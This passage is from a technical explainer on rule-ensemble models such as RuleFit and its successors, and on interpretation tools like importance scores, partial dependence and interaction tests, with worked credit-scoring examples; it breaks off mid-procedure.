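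The number of leaves in each tree is also random. It is two plus the whole part of a number drawn from an exponential distribution. At the default setting, about 39% of the trees have two leaves, 24% have three and 2% have ten or more. Large trees have more deep nodes than shallow ones, so they produce mostly long rules, while the many small trees add short ones. The default of 333 trees gives about 2,000 rules. If the user sets the average size to two leaves, every rule has only one condition and the model has no interactions.

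### Linear terms and the lasso

It takes many rules to represent a linear effect. Suppose each recent inquiry (a lender's request to see someone's credit file) adds 0.15 to the log-odds of default. Reproducing this takes one rule for "at least one inquiry", another for "at least two" and so on, each with a weight of 0.15. RuleFit therefore also includes every numerical variable as a linear term, after capping extreme values, typically at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. If the 97.5th percentile is six inquiries, this term contributes the same amount for an applicant with 15 inquiries as for an applicant with six.

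Friedman and Popescu showed the benefit of combining rules with linear terms on simulated data that they had built to favour the combination. In these data, 30 variables had linear effects and another five had a strongly nonlinear joint effect. Linear terms alone did poorly, rules alone did somewhat better, and the combination was the most accurate. On a set of 100 much more irregular functions, adding the linear terms made virtually no difference, but it did no harm.

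The model and the way of fitting it are then:

```
F = a0 + a1·r1 + a2·r2 + ... + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + ...

Choose the weights that minimise
    total loss + λ × (|a1| + |a2| + ... + |b1| + |b2| + ...)
```

Each r is a rule and each x is a trimmed variable. The penalty is the lasso, which adds λ times the absolute value of each weight to the loss. A weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the loss by more than λ per unit. XGBoost's λ multiplies the squares of the leaf values, and a square is negligible close to zero, so that penalty shrinks a value without removing it. RuleFit chooses the λ that gives the smallest error on data kept out of the fitting, which typically leaves 80% to 90% of the weights at zero. Because the regression fits all the weights together, a late rule can replace an early one, whereas ordinary boosting leaves earlier trees unchanged.

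With log loss, F is the log-odds of default. For yes-or-no outcomes, Friedman and Popescu instead coded the outcomes as −1 and 1, cut F off at those two values and squared the difference between the outcome and F, which limits the effect of mislabelled records. The probability is then (1 + F)/2, so a rule adds a fixed amount to the probability rather than to the log-odds. Later credit applications mostly use log-odds, as scorecards do.

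### Why rare rules pay more

The lasso penalises weights by their size, so the scale of each term matters. A rule with support s has a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s)), which is 0.5 for a rule that is true for half the records and about 0.1 for a rule that is true for 1% or 99% of them. The 1% rule needs a weight about five times as large as the 50% rule to have the same typical effect on the predictions, so its penalty is also about five times as large.

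Statisticians commonly avoid this by first dividing each term by its standard deviation. Friedman and Popescu deliberately left the rules unscaled because a rare rule has little evidence behind it. In a file of 5,000 records, a rule that is true for 1% of them describes 50 people. A rule that is true for 99% depends on the same number, because it equals 1 minus its opposite, and swapping the two changes only the constant and the sign of the weight. They did rescale the linear terms, to a standard deviation of 0.4, the average for rules whose supports are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

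For a lender, the choice works against rules about rare but serious events, such as a recent bankruptcy, though a rule that covers few cases can still get a large weight. When Friedman and Popescu modelled house prices in 506 Boston neighbourhoods, the rule with the largest weight applied to only five of them, in Back Bay and Beacon Hill, and added about $10,000 to the predicted price.

### Scoring one applicant

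Here is a small rule ensemble with three rules and one linear term:

```
log-odds = −2.2
           + 0.9  × (utilisation above 70% and a late payment)
           + 0.5  × (credit file under 24 months old)
           − 0.6  × (utilisation at most 30% and no late payment)
           + 0.15 × (number of inquiries)
```

An applicant uses 85% of her credit limit and has a late payment, an 18-month-old file and two inquiries. The rules with weights of 0.9 and 0.5 are true for her, the rule with a weight of −0.6 is false, and her inquiries add 0.3. Her log-odds of default are −2.2 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.5, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38%. An applicant with no inquiries for whom no rule is true has log-odds of −2.2, or a 10% probability of default.

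The arithmetic is as easy as a scorecard's, and it also shows what would have changed the result. Without the late payment, her estimate would be 20%. It would be the same if she had the late payment but used 60% of her limit, since the 0.9 applies only when both conditions hold. With a cutoff of 14%, neither change would get her approved. With no late payment and utilisation of 25%, her estimate would be 12%, below the cutoff.

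Describing the whole model takes more care, because two of the rules share the same two variables. Adding them up gives:

| | Utilisation up to 30% | 30–70% | Above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late payment | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Late payment | 0 | 0 | +0.9 |

A late payment raises the log-odds by 0.6 for people who use little of their credit and by 0.9 for people who use a lot, but has no effect for people in between. No lender would choose this pattern on purpose, yet neither rule looks odd on its own. A reviewer would notice the problem only by adding up every rule that mentions late payments, which takes much longer with three hundred rules than with three.

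### The 2008 comparison with boosted trees

Friedman and Popescu compared four methods on 100 simulated datasets, each with 10,000 records, 40 variables, a different random function and noise as large as the signal. The first was a boosted model of 500 six-leaf trees. The second, RuleFit without linear terms, also started from 500 six-leaf trees. Each tree gave ten rules, making 5,000 candidates, and about 10% of them kept a non-zero weight. The third was a shorter version of RuleFit that used only the first 200 trees. The fourth, ISLE, kept RuleFit's 500 trees whole and used the lasso to reweight them.

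For a numerical outcome, RuleFit was the best or close to it on nearly all of the datasets, and was clearly worse than another method on only about five. Its average advantage was slight. The 200-tree version of RuleFit was competitive with the boosted model but somewhat worse than ISLE. For a yes-or-no outcome, RuleFit had the lowest error rate on almost every dataset, and even the 200-tree version was substantially better than both tree methods.

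The yes-or-no result is weaker evidence about lending than it appears. Friedman and Popescu produced those outcomes by cutting the numerical ones at the median, so half the cases fell in each class, and they counted wrong classifications. Defaulters are usually a small minority, and a lender needs probabilities as well as classifications. The simulated functions were also highly irregular, while the effect of, say, income on default is mostly smooth. The simulation shows that breaking trees into rules and reweighting them need not reduce accuracy, but keeping 10% of 5,000 rules still leaves about 500.

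### Hundreds of terms

The default settings produced shorter models, but they were still long. Friedman and Popescu made an artificial dataset of 5,000 records and 100 variables, 92 of which had no effect on the outcome. RuleFit's model had 351 terms. Its average absolute error was 49% of the error from always predicting the median, compared with 61% for a version without interactions and 69% for linear terms alone. The six most important terms gave a fair picture of the true function and used no irrelevant variables, but every prediction also depended on the other 345 terms.

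On the Boston housing data the model had 215 terms, or about one for every two neighbourhoods. Its error was 0.33, compared with 0.37 without interactions and 0.49 for linear terms alone. Two of its nine most important terms apply only where pollution is below 0.67. One adds $2,260 to the predicted price where the average house has more than 6.62 rooms, and the other adds $1,300 where it has more than 6.64. Together they approximate a gradual rise in price, but a reader has to notice that they are practically one rule. A slightly different sample would probably divide the $3,560 between them differently, which is a milder form of the instability of single trees.

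Later researchers mostly used RuleFit as a baseline. Newer methods have usually either matched its accuracy with fewer rules or been much more accurate when both were limited to ten or fifteen rules. RuleFit still does well when there is no limit on length.

### Why the lasso makes poor short models

Raising λ shortens a model, but it also shrinks the weights that remain. In the simplest case, with squared error and uncorrelated terms on the same scale, the lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount. Suppose three terms should have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. A penalty just large enough to remove the 0.5 also cuts the 0.9 to 0.4 and the 0.6 to 0.1. All the predictions move towards the average, so a credit model underestimates the risk of the riskiest applicants and overestimates the risk of the safest. This effect is small in a model with 351 terms, which has a small λ, but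 larger in a model with ten terms, which needs a large λ.

Trees grown on the same data also produce similar rules. In *FIRE*, Liu and Mazumder (2023) found many pairs of rules with correlations close to 1 in a collection of 500 trees of depth two, and the lasso is poor at selecting a few terms from many highly correlated ones. Their method uses a penalty that stops growing once a weight is large. In the example, its most selective setting would drop the 0.5 and leave the 0.9 and the 0.6 unchanged. The method also penalises differences between the weights of neighbouring leaves, which favours rules from the same part of a tree. These rules share conditions, so they are quicker to read.

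The test used 25 public datasets, with a forest of 500 depth-three trees for each, and limited every method to fewer than 15 rules. FIRE's median test error was 46% lower than RuleFit's. When Liu and Mazumder tried to predict which districts would respond to the US census, ten FIRE rules matched the full forest, with a mean squared error of 8.64%, while eleven RuleFit rules had an error of 12.42%. With a stronger preference for shared conditions, FIRE's error rose to 9.44%, but a reader had to look at only 13 conditions, compared with 33 for RuleFit. Their detailed examples concern topics such as house prices, crime and census response, not loans.

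The RuleFit in this comparison was weaker than the original. Liu and Mazumder define it as choosing only among the leaves of the trees, with no linear terms. In the 2008 procedure, the lasso can also choose linear terms and the shorter rules from the nodes above the leaves. It is unclear how much of the 46% this difference explains, but the shrinkage would hurt a ten-rule lasso model either way.

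### Making rules to order

RuleFit can only select rules that appear in its trees. *Generalized Linear Rule Models* (Wei, Dash and colleagues, 2019) instead creates rules during the regression, using column generation. The procedure starts from a lasso regression on one-condition rules. It then searches for a new rule that would reduce the loss by more than its penalty, adds it, refits all the weights and repeats. It stops when it finds none. The penalty rises with the number of conditions, so a longer rule must reduce the loss by more to be added. If the search is exact, the result is the best possible weighted sum of rules for that penalty. Most of the experiments used a faster approximate search, so their results lack that guarantee.

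A new rule's score is the number of defaults among the applicants for whom it is true, minus the number the current model predicts for them, divided by the number of applicants in the file. The rule enters the model if the absolute value of its score exceeds its penalty. In the invented file, 100 people have utilisation above 70% and a late payment, and 40 of them defaulted. A model that gives everyone a 10% chance of default predicts 10 defaults in this group, so the rule scores (40 − 10)/1,000 = 0.03. Once one-condition rules have accounted for utilisation and late payments separately, the model predicts about 38.6 defaults, and the score falls to 0.0014. The two-condition rule then enters only if its penalty is below 0.0014.

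When the search ends, Wei and colleagues refit the remaining rules without any penalty, which undoes the shrinkage. They compared their models with RuleFit on 16 classification datasets, including the HELOC data. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. They measured length by counting each rule as 1 plus 0.2 for each condition, and each plain variable as 1.

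| Model on the HELOC data | Brier score | Weighted length |
|---|---|---|
| One-condition rules only | 0.179 | 93 |
| One-condition rules and linear terms | 0.178 | 81 |
| Column generation | 0.179 | 73 |
| Column generation and linear terms | 0.178 | 52 |
| RuleFit, rules only | 0.180 | 240 |
| RuleFit with linear terms | 0.179 | 183 |
| Boosted trees | 0.180 | – |

The standard errors are 0.001 to 0.002, so all seven models tie on accuracy. The RuleFit models were more than three times as long as their column-generation counterparts. Rules with a single condition did as well as everything else, so interactions added nothing that the Brier score could detect on these borrowers. In this respect the HELOC data resemble Friedman's shopping-mall income data more than his garnet data. The comparison put boosting at a slight disadvantage, because every tree and rule method could split a numerical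 variable only at its deciles.

Over all 16 datasets, RuleFit and column generation, both with linear terms, had almost the same average rank for accuracy (3.59 and 3.56 among eight methods, where 1 is best), ahead of boosted trees at 5.31. Wei and colleagues had to use a Python version of RuleFit because the original code was no longer maintained, and the Python version sometimes did not work properly. On one dataset of liver patients, it kept no rules and scored exactly 0.250, the result of predicting 50% for everyone. Predicting the average rate would have scored at least as well. This looks like a fault in the software rather than the method.

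When Liu and Mazumder later included column generation in their own comparison, FIRE's median error was 42% lower than that of column generation without the final refit, but only 24% lower when column generation included the refit. They suggest that the refit may explain part of the advantage that Wei and colleagues found over RuleFit. If so, a RuleFit user could recover some of the lost accuracy by refitting the chosen rules without the penalty, which takes one ordinary regression.

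### Shortening the rules themselves

A model with ten rules is still hard to read if each has seven conditions. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) therefore limits both the number of rules and their depth. The method selects nodes in a finished collection of trees to be the ends of rules. Once it selects a node, it can't select any node below it, so selecting a node near the top shortens a long rule. The total can't exceed a limit K, where each rule counts as one unit, one unit per condition or one unit per distinct variable, depending on what the user wants to keep small.

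This is a hard search problem because every node is a yes-or-no choice. For a collection of 100 trees of depth three, with about 1,500 nodes, their algorithm found the provably best set of 20 rules in under two seconds, while two commercial solvers failed to do so in three hours. For larger collections they use an approximate version, which takes about four minutes to produce models of many sizes from 500 trees of depth seven. A user can then see how accuracy changes with length and choose a model.

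Liu and colleagues tested the approximate version on 25 datasets with numerical outcomes, none of them about credit, and allowed 10 to 25 rules. They measured R², the share of the variation in new data that the model explains. The new method's R² was higher than that of FIRE, the strongest rival, by about 8% when the rules came from trees of depth three, 20% for depth five and 50% for depth seven. Its advantage over RuleFit also grew with depth. They attribute this to the rivals' inability to shorten rules. That is true of the versions that choose only among leaves, but the RuleFit of 2008 has the shorter rules among its candidates, so the comparison may again understate how well RuleFit performs.

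The comparison with the full model matters more for a lender. The median loss of R² against the original boosted trees was about 10% with ten rules and about 5% with 25. When Liu and colleagues aimed to get within 1%, their models were typically 190 times smaller than the originals, but they still had several hundred nodes because the originals had about 100,000.

They also showed the result as a scorecard for predicting how many days a patient will spend in intensive care. On data from 21,023 admissions and 217 variables, a single tree reached an R² of 0.21, a boosted model 0.32 and ten extracted rules 0.31. Each row of the card lists a rule's conditions and the days it adds or subtracts. For instance, one row adds 2.35 days for patients on a ventilator in the first 24 hours who had not come to the cardiac recovery unit and had no non-invasive breathing support. On a credit scorecard, an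 applicant falls into exactly one group per variable, so the utilisation rows show the whole effect of utilisation. On this card, five of the ten rules combine ventilation or its settings with something else, and a patient can satisfy several of them at once, so no single row shows the whole effect of a ventilator.

The same method needs some adaptation to predict default. It minimises squared error, and a sum of rules fitted that way to a default flag can produce an estimated probability below 0% or above 100%.

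### Searching for the best next rule

Another way to get a short model is to make each rule as good as possible. Boley, Teshuva and colleagues (2021), in *Better Short than Greedy*, boosted single rules instead of trees, setting the weight of each new rule with XGBoost's formula for leaf values. They replaced the usual greedy search, which picks one condition at a time as when growing a tree, with a search that finds the best rule of any length.

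Trying every combination of conditions would take too long, so the search discards groups of rules that can't have the highest score. In the first round on the invented file, every applicant has an estimate of 10%. Without a penalty, a rule's score is the square of its summed residuals divided by its sum of p(1 − p), and "utilisation above 70% and a late payment" scores 30²/9 = 100. If another condition covers only 11 defaulters, then even a further condition that picked out exactly those 11 would give a rule that scores 99, so the search can drop the original condition and every rule that extends it. After one initial sort, computing this bound takes time proportional to the number of people covered.

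A greedy search fails when conditions matter together but not separately. One test problem was to tell from a finished game of noughts and crosses whether crosses had won. With five rules, the exact search found one rule about the centre square and four for winning lines, such as three crosses in the top row. The greedy search's second rule, for boards with a cross in the bottom right corner and a blank centre, was nearly useless.

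Boley and colleagues used 24 datasets, none of them on credit, and averaged each method's score over models of one to ten rules. On all 24, the exact search beat the greedy search, which beat RuleFit. The exact search's gain over the greedy search was often small, below 0.01 on ten datasets and above 0.05 on only two. The exact search took up to an hour and 40 minutes to find ten rules, on a dataset of just 1,470 people.

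RuleFit fell behind by much more. For video game sales its short models had an average R² of 0.12, against 0.84 for greedily boosted rules and 0.86 for the best ones. Shrinkage probably explains much of this, but it can't explain the low AUCs, because AUC measures ranking and pulling all predictions towards the average doesn't change their order. On three classification problems RuleFit's average AUC was exactly 0.500, the same as guessing. Even one useful rule would do better, so most likely no setting of λ produced a usable model with so few rules. Without a limit on length, RuleFit kept between 35 and 991 rules and scored higher on 21 of the 24 datasets than the short models did on average. On the other three, which included predicting which customers would leave a phone company, a handful of rules captured nearly everything.

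### Conditions on weighted sums

Each condition in these rules compares one variable with a threshold, so a model needs many conditions to approximate a slanted boundary. If default depends on debt relative to income, and the file holds debt and income separately, a rule model has to combine many conditions like "debt above 20,000 and income below 30,000". An analyst would add the ratio as a variable. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles* (Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2025) lets the algorithm look for such combinations by allowing conditions on weighted sums. In its example about forged banknotes, several rules are replaced by the single condition that 2.81 times the variance of the image plus 1.5 times its skewness is at least −0.28.

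The algorithm still adds one rule at a time. To find a condition, it fits a small logistic regression to predict the sign of each record's residual, giving more weight to records with larger residuals. The lasso limits the regression to one variable at first. The algorithm allows a second variable, and then a third, only if each addition clearly reduces the loss on separate data.

On ten datasets, five with numerical and five with yes-or-no outcomes, this method needed the least complexity to reach the same loss as ordinary boosted rules. Complexity here means the number of rules, thresholds and variables in use. Median complexity fell from 30 to 6 on the banknote data and from 36 to 22 on the house price data, and by more than half on most of the datasets. Behzadimanesh and colleagues trained on at most 500 records, did not compare the method with RuleFit and used no credit data.

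They count a weighted sum as only slightly more complicated than a simple threshold, which is debatable for lending. A condition such as "0.8 × utilisation + 1.3 × late payments − 0.4 × file age is at least 0.9" is a small scorecard inside a rule, with an all-or-nothing result. The method also puts variables on a common scale before fitting, so the weights don't refer to percentages or years. A declined applicant could check "utilisation above 70%" against her own statement, but would need help with the sum. For debt and income, the analyst's ratio is easier to explain than anything the regression is likely to find.

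### Probabilities that a lender can use

A rule can also give a probability, such as "these applicants default 4% of the time". This probability is hard to estimate accurately because the search for rules favours groups that look extreme by chance. Among thousands of small groups, some will contain five borrowers who all repaid, so their raw estimated default probability is 0%.

*RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) addresses this with a method that condenses a collection of trees into a list of rules. It builds on RuleCOSI+, which combines the trees' rules, prunes them and removes unneeded conditions. RuleCOSI+ uses the raw share of each outcome, both in its search and in the final rules. RCProb instead estimates a candidate rule's probability from its separate conditions, each of which covers many more records than the whole rule, and smooths the counts. For a final rule, it blends this estimate with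 a second one that draws on the original trees' predictions. Suppose the trees give the five borrowers an 8% chance of default, and the method treats that as equivalent to ten extra records. The second estimate is then (0 + 0.8)/(5 + 10), or 5.3%. The fewer records a rule covers, the more the blend relies on the second estimate.

The tests covered 23 datasets, 18 of them with two outcomes, and used both random forests and boosted trees as the source of the rules. RCProb's median log loss was 72% lower than RuleCOSI+'s for forests and 63% lower for boosted trees. Its lists were also nearly 40% shorter, and the tests showed no difference in how well the two methods classified. Part of the improvement in log loss comes from how badly raw shares do on that measure, since a single default among people with an estimate of 0% makes the loss enormous. A fairer comparison is with RuleCOSI+ after its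 probabilities have been separately corrected on held-out data. RCProb also did better than this version on six datasets, though correcting RCProb's own probabilities improved them further.

Obregon cites consumer credit as a reason to care about calibration, but his main figures are medians over all the datasets, so they don't show how well RCProb works on loans. He compared it with other ways of condensing trees, but not with RuleFit, whose rules don't have their own probabilities.

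RuleFit also adds up the contributions of every rule that is true, whereas an RCProb list can give each applicant the first rule that fits, much as a tree assigns a leaf. A loan officer then has one rule and one probability to pass on. But a rule in a list applies only to people who match none of the rules above it. Boley and colleagues point out that this makes such rules hard to interpret, because the reader has to know the earlier rules, while a rule in a sum adds the same amount wherever it is true.

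## Reading the whole model: variable importance, partial dependence and interactions

A boosted model of 500 trees is too large to understand by reading it, and a RuleFit model with 300 terms is only a little easier. Friedman's 2001 paper summarises a model by giving each variable a number for how much the model uses it, and by drawing a curve of how the prediction changes as the variable changes. In 2008 he and Popescu added measures for individual rules and a test for interactions. These tools describe the model, not the borrowers, so if a model is wrong about late payments, an accurate summary of it will be wrong about them too.

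### Relative importance

Friedman measures a variable's importance by the splits that use it. A split that divides a group into parts of n₁ and n₂ records reduces the squared error by

```
n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × (difference between the averages of the two parts)²
```

A variable's squared importance in a tree is the total reduction in squared error from all the splits on that variable. For a boosted model, Friedman averages these totals over the trees, takes the square root and rescales the results so that the top variable scores 100.

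In the first four-leaf tree for the invented file of 1,000 applicants, the top split, on utilisation, separates 300 people with a default rate of 21.7% from 700 with a rate of 5%. This reduces the squared error by 5.8. The split on late payments reduces it by 5.0 and the split on file age by 0.7. Utilisation therefore scores 100, late payments 93 and file age 35. In the tree that results from the credit bureau's three corrections, late payments score 100, utilisation 78 and file age 39.

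A single tree has so few splits that a variable can score zero because a similar variable gave a slightly better split every time. Friedman thought this was less of a problem in boosting, where hundreds of trees give each variable many more chances. He admitted that the measure rests on heuristic arguments, so he tested it on a case with a known answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten uncorrelated variables with weights of size 1 to 10, plus noise as large as the signal. The measure ranked the variables correctly in all ten random samples, and on average the variable with a weight of 5 scored 52 and the one with a weight of 9 scored 90.

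The measure can go wrong when variables interact. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, showed that a variable's score can fall when the model relies on it more. Their example used fever and cough, but the same arithmetic applies to credit. Suppose that high utilisation and late payments divide applicants into four equal groups, and that a tree gives 80 points to people with both and none to anyone else. The first split, on utilisation, reduces the squared error by 400 per applicant, and the second, on late payments, reduces it by 800.

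If the model also adds 10 points for anyone with a late payment, the new tree splits on late payments first, for a reduction of 625, and then on utilisation, for a reduction of 800. Late payments drop from first to second in importance, although the model now uses them more. This happens because most of the joint effect is attributed to whichever variable the tree splits on last. Lundberg and Lee addressed the problem with Shapley values, which average each variable's contribution over every order in which the variables could come.

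### Rules that matter overall and rules that matter to one applicant

A rule ensemble is a weighted sum, so it allows a more direct measure. Friedman and Popescu define a rule's importance as the size of its weight times its standard deviation, |a| × √(s(1 − s)), where s is the support. For a linear term, importance is the size of the weight times the standard deviation of the variable.

For a single applicant, the importance of a rule is |a| × |r − s|, where r is 1 if the rule is true for her and 0 if not. This is how far her log-odds would move if the lender deleted the rule and adjusted the constant to keep the average prediction the same. The rule's overall importance is the root mean square of these values across applicants.

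This example uses the four-term model from the previous section, whose three rules have supports of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. We assume applicants have one inquiry on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The applicant is the one with 85% utilisation, a late payment, an 18-month-old file and two inquiries.

| Term | Weight | Importance overall | Importance for this applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation above 70% and a late payment | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
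| Credit file under 24 months old | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Utilisation at most 30% and no late payment | −0.6 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Number of inquiries | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The rule with the highest overall importance is the least important of the three for this applicant, so a lender that used the overall ranking to explain her refusal would start with the wrong rule. The rule is false for her, and missing a reduction that 40% of people get moves her only 0.24 from the average. The rule about high utilisation and late payments has an importance of only 0.09 for the 90% of people for whom it is false, but 0.81 for the other 10%.

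The formula drops the sign, so a rule that lowers someone's risk can rank as high as one that raises it. A lender explaining a refusal should keep the signs. Here all four terms raise the applicant's log-odds above the average, and the last column adds up to 1.60, the gap between her log-odds of −0.5 and the average of −2.1.

Friedman and Popescu calculate the importance of variables by dividing each rule's importance equally among the variables in it. For this applicant, utilisation and late payments each get half of 0.81 plus half of 0.24, about 0.53, and file age gets 0.40. The equal division is only a convention, and it gives utilisation and late payments the same importance for every applicant because they appear in the same two rules.

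A lender can also average the individual figures over a group, such as everyone it declined. In the Boston housing data, the share of lower-status residents was more than twice as important as any other variable for the tenth of neighbourhoods with the lowest predicted prices. For the tenth with the highest predicted prices, the number of rooms was the most important variable.

### Partial dependence

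An importance score gives neither the direction of an effect nor its shape. Partial dependence gives both:

```
PD(v) = average over all applicants i of F(v, applicant i's other values)
```

To draw the curve for utilisation, the lender sets everyone's utilisation to 10%, leaves their other values alone, scores them all and averages the results. It then repeats this at 20%, 30% and so on.

In the four-term model, only two rules involve utilisation or late payments. Suppose the applicants divide as follows. Each cell gives the share of applicants and what the two rules together add to their log-odds:

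| | Utilisation up to 30% | 30–70% | Above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 40%, −0.6 | 20%, 0 | 20%, 0 |
| Late payment | 2%, 0 | 8%, 0 | 10%, +0.9 |

When everyone's utilisation is set to 85%, the 20% of applicants with a late payment get 0.9 and the rest get 0, so the average is 0.18. At 10% utilisation, the 80% without a late payment get −0.6 and the rest get 0, so the average is −0.48. Between 30% and 70% the average is zero. The curve therefore rises by 0.48 at 30% and by 0.18 at 70%.

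The simpler method of averaging the scores of only those applicants who actually have utilisation above 70% would give 0.30 instead of 0.18. A third of them have a late payment, compared with a fifth of all applicants, so this average mixes some of the effect of late payments into the effect of utilisation. Friedman rejected the method for that reason.

The same calculation for late payments gives an average increase of 0.52 in the log-odds. The average is correct, but it doesn't show that a late payment adds nothing in the middle band. Partial dependence on both variables at once would show this.

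Friedman pointed out that a partial dependence curve fully describes a variable's effect if that effect adds to the effect of the other variables or multiplies it. A model of two-leaf trees always meets this condition on the log-odds scale, so its curves together describe the whole model. He used two-leaf trees to predict the incomes of shopping-mall customers, and the curves were unsurprising, with income peaking between the ages of 45 and 54. In the garnet data, predicted titanium hardly depended on gallium when zirconium was at its lowest but depended on it more and more as zirconium rose, so no single curve for gallium could represent the relationship. To check for this problem, Friedman suggested drawing separate curves for a few randomly chosen records and comparing their shapes.

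### A fast pass through the trees

Computing partial dependence directly is slow, because a curve with 50 points for 105,000 borrowers takes more than five million scorings. Friedman found a shortcut for trees that works without going back to the data. For each point on the curve, the algorithm starts down the tree with a weight of 1. At a test on the variable of interest, it follows the matching branch. At any other test, it follows both branches and divides the weight between them in proportion to the training records that went each way. The result is the weighted average of the values in the leaves it reaches.

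At a utilisation of 82% in the first four-leaf tree, the pass follows the upper branch to the test for late payments. Of the 300 training records that reached this test, 100 had a late payment, so the pass gives ⅓ × 40% + ⅔ × 12.5% = 21.7%. The direct calculation instead uses the share among all 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom have a late payment, and gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 18%.

The shortcut went wrong because late payments are more common among heavy users of credit, and the tree counts them only after it has selected those people. A larger tree that tested late payments first and utilisation second could make the same predictions for everyone, and the shortcut would then give 18%. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that this can happen when inputs are correlated and that more data doesn't fix it.

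To measure how often this matters, they fitted XGBoost models to public benchmark datasets and compared the importance of the main effects and interactions under each method. On 33 of 96 datasets, the weighted pass differed from the exact calculation by more than 30% for at least one leading effect. The direct formula, applied to a random sample of just 100 records, differed by that much on only nine.

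Their own algorithm is both exact and fast. It sends the background records through each tree once and, for each set of variables, stores how many would reach each leaf if the tree ignored its tests on those variables. Each new point then needs only the stored counts. For a small model with seven variables and 8,000 records, this cut the time to compute every possible partial dependence from 3.8 hours to 1.3 seconds. A bank therefore has little reason to use the approximate version, at least with shallow trees, though the storage grows quickly with depth.

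### Testing for interactions

Two variables can appear in the same rule without interacting. If "utilisation above 70% and a late payment" and "utilisation above 70% and no late payment" have the same weight, their combined effect depends only on utilisation. Friedman and Popescu therefore test for interactions in the whole model rather than in individual rules.

If utilisation and late payments don't interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of the two separate ones. The H statistic measures how far this fails:

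```
H² = sum of (PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k)² / sum of (PD_jk)²
```

PD_j and PD_k are the partial dependences on variables j and k, and PD_jk is the joint one, each with its average subtracted. Both sums run over all the applicants. H² is the share of the variation in the joint effect that the two separate curves don't account for, so it is zero if there is no interaction.

In the four-term model, H² for utilisation and late payments is 0.13, so H is 0.36. About half of the discrepancy comes from the 8% of applicants with a late payment and medium utilisation. The separate curves overstate these applicants' log-odds by 0.42.

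A similar statistic tests whether one variable interacts with any of the others, and another tests whether three variables interact jointly or only in pairs. H² is a share of the pair's own variation, so it can be large for two variables that hardly affect the score. To find only the influential interactions, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variation of the whole model instead.

H is almost never exactly zero, because any model fitted to a sample picks up some accidental interactions. To judge whether 0.36 is a lot, the lender needs to know what H looks like when there is no interaction at all. Friedman and Popescu simulate this:

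```
1. Fit a model without interactions, using only two-leaf trees
2. Give every real applicant an artificial outcome, drawn at random
   with the probability of default from that model
3. Fit the full model, with interactions allowed, to the artificial outcomes
4. Calculate H for the new model
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4
```

The artificial file has the same applicants as the real one but no true interactions, so any H it gives comes from chance or from relationships among the inputs. In their examples, Friedman and Popescu used ten artificial files, subtracted their average H from the real file's H and compared the difference with the standard deviation of the ten values. If that standard deviation were 0.05, a real H of 0.36 would be strong evidence of an interaction if the artificial files averaged 0.10, but no evidence if they averaged 0.33.

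The procedure works for any model that produces scores, including a boosted one, but it requires ten extra fits. On the Boston data, it found that the effect of house size depends on pollution and on the pupil–teacher ratio, but found no three-way interactions involving house size.

### A test with a known answer

Friedman and Popescu tried all these tools on the artificial dataset for which RuleFit needed 351 terms, and whose true function they had written. The first three variables raise the outcome strongly only when all three are high. The fourth and fifth interact, the sixth has a hump-shaped effect, the seventh and eighth have straight-line effects in opposite directions, and the other 92 have no effect. The noise had half the standard deviation of the true function.

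The importance scores separated the eight real variables from the rest. No irrelevant variable scored more than 5% of what the real ones did. The H statistics found strong interactions for the first three variables, weaker ones for the fourth and fifth, and none for the sixth to tenth. Follow-up tests showed a three-way interaction among the first three, and showed that the fourth and fifth interact only with each other. These results all match the true function.

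The errors reported earlier for these data (49%, 61% and 69%) included noise that no model could predict. Measured against the true function, on a scale where always predicting the median has an error of 1, RuleFit's average error was 0.18, compared with 0.43 for a version without interactions and 0.58 for linear terms alone. Allowing interactions therefore reduced the error by 58% compared with the version without them.

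Friedman and Popescu's test was easy because they generated every variable independently, whereas most of the useful variables in a credit file overlap. They also noted that interactions in real functions are rarely so clearly either strong or absent.

### Records that cannot exist

Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so an applicant who owes 4,100 on a limit of 5,000 has a utilisation of 82%. To draw the partial dependence curve for utilisation, the lender sets hers to 10% but leaves her balance and limit unchanged. No real applicant can have that combination, so the training data contained none like it, and the model's score for this record depends on which of the three variables its trees happened to split on.

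A simple case shows how much this can distort the curve. Suppose every applicant has a limit of 5,000, so that utilisation above 70% and a balance above 3,500 are the same thing, and 30% of applicants meet the condition. These three models give every real applicant the same log-odds:

| What the model adds to the log-odds | Rise in the partial dependence curve for utilisation |
|---|---|
| 0.9 if utilisation is above 70% | 0.90 |
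| 0.45 if utilisation is above 70%, and 0.45 if the balance is above 3,500 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 if utilisation is above 70% and the balance is above 3,500 | 0.27 |

In the last model, H for utilisation and balance is 0.4, but the two don't interact in any meaningful sense, since no applicant could meet one condition without the other. Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious and warn that even a very accurate model can contain substantial ones when its inputs are highly correlated.

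A tree normally chooses the split with the largest improvement. Their remedy is to multiply that improvement by a factor greater than 1 if the variable already appears higher up on the same path. Once a tree has split on utilisation, it is then more likely to split on utilisation again than on the balance, so the two rarely end up in the same rule. They recommend the largest factor that doesn't reduce accuracy on held-out data, because too large a factor would also block real interactions.

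This makes the third model in the table unlikely but not the second, because the balance can still enter through other rules. The simulated files help with the false interactions that remain. They contain the same correlated inputs, so the same false interactions tend to appear in them and raise the level that a real interaction has to exceed.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, replaced partial dependence with a curve that never moves an applicant far from her real values. For utilisation, the calculation is:

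```
1. Divide utilisation into intervals with equal numbers of applicants
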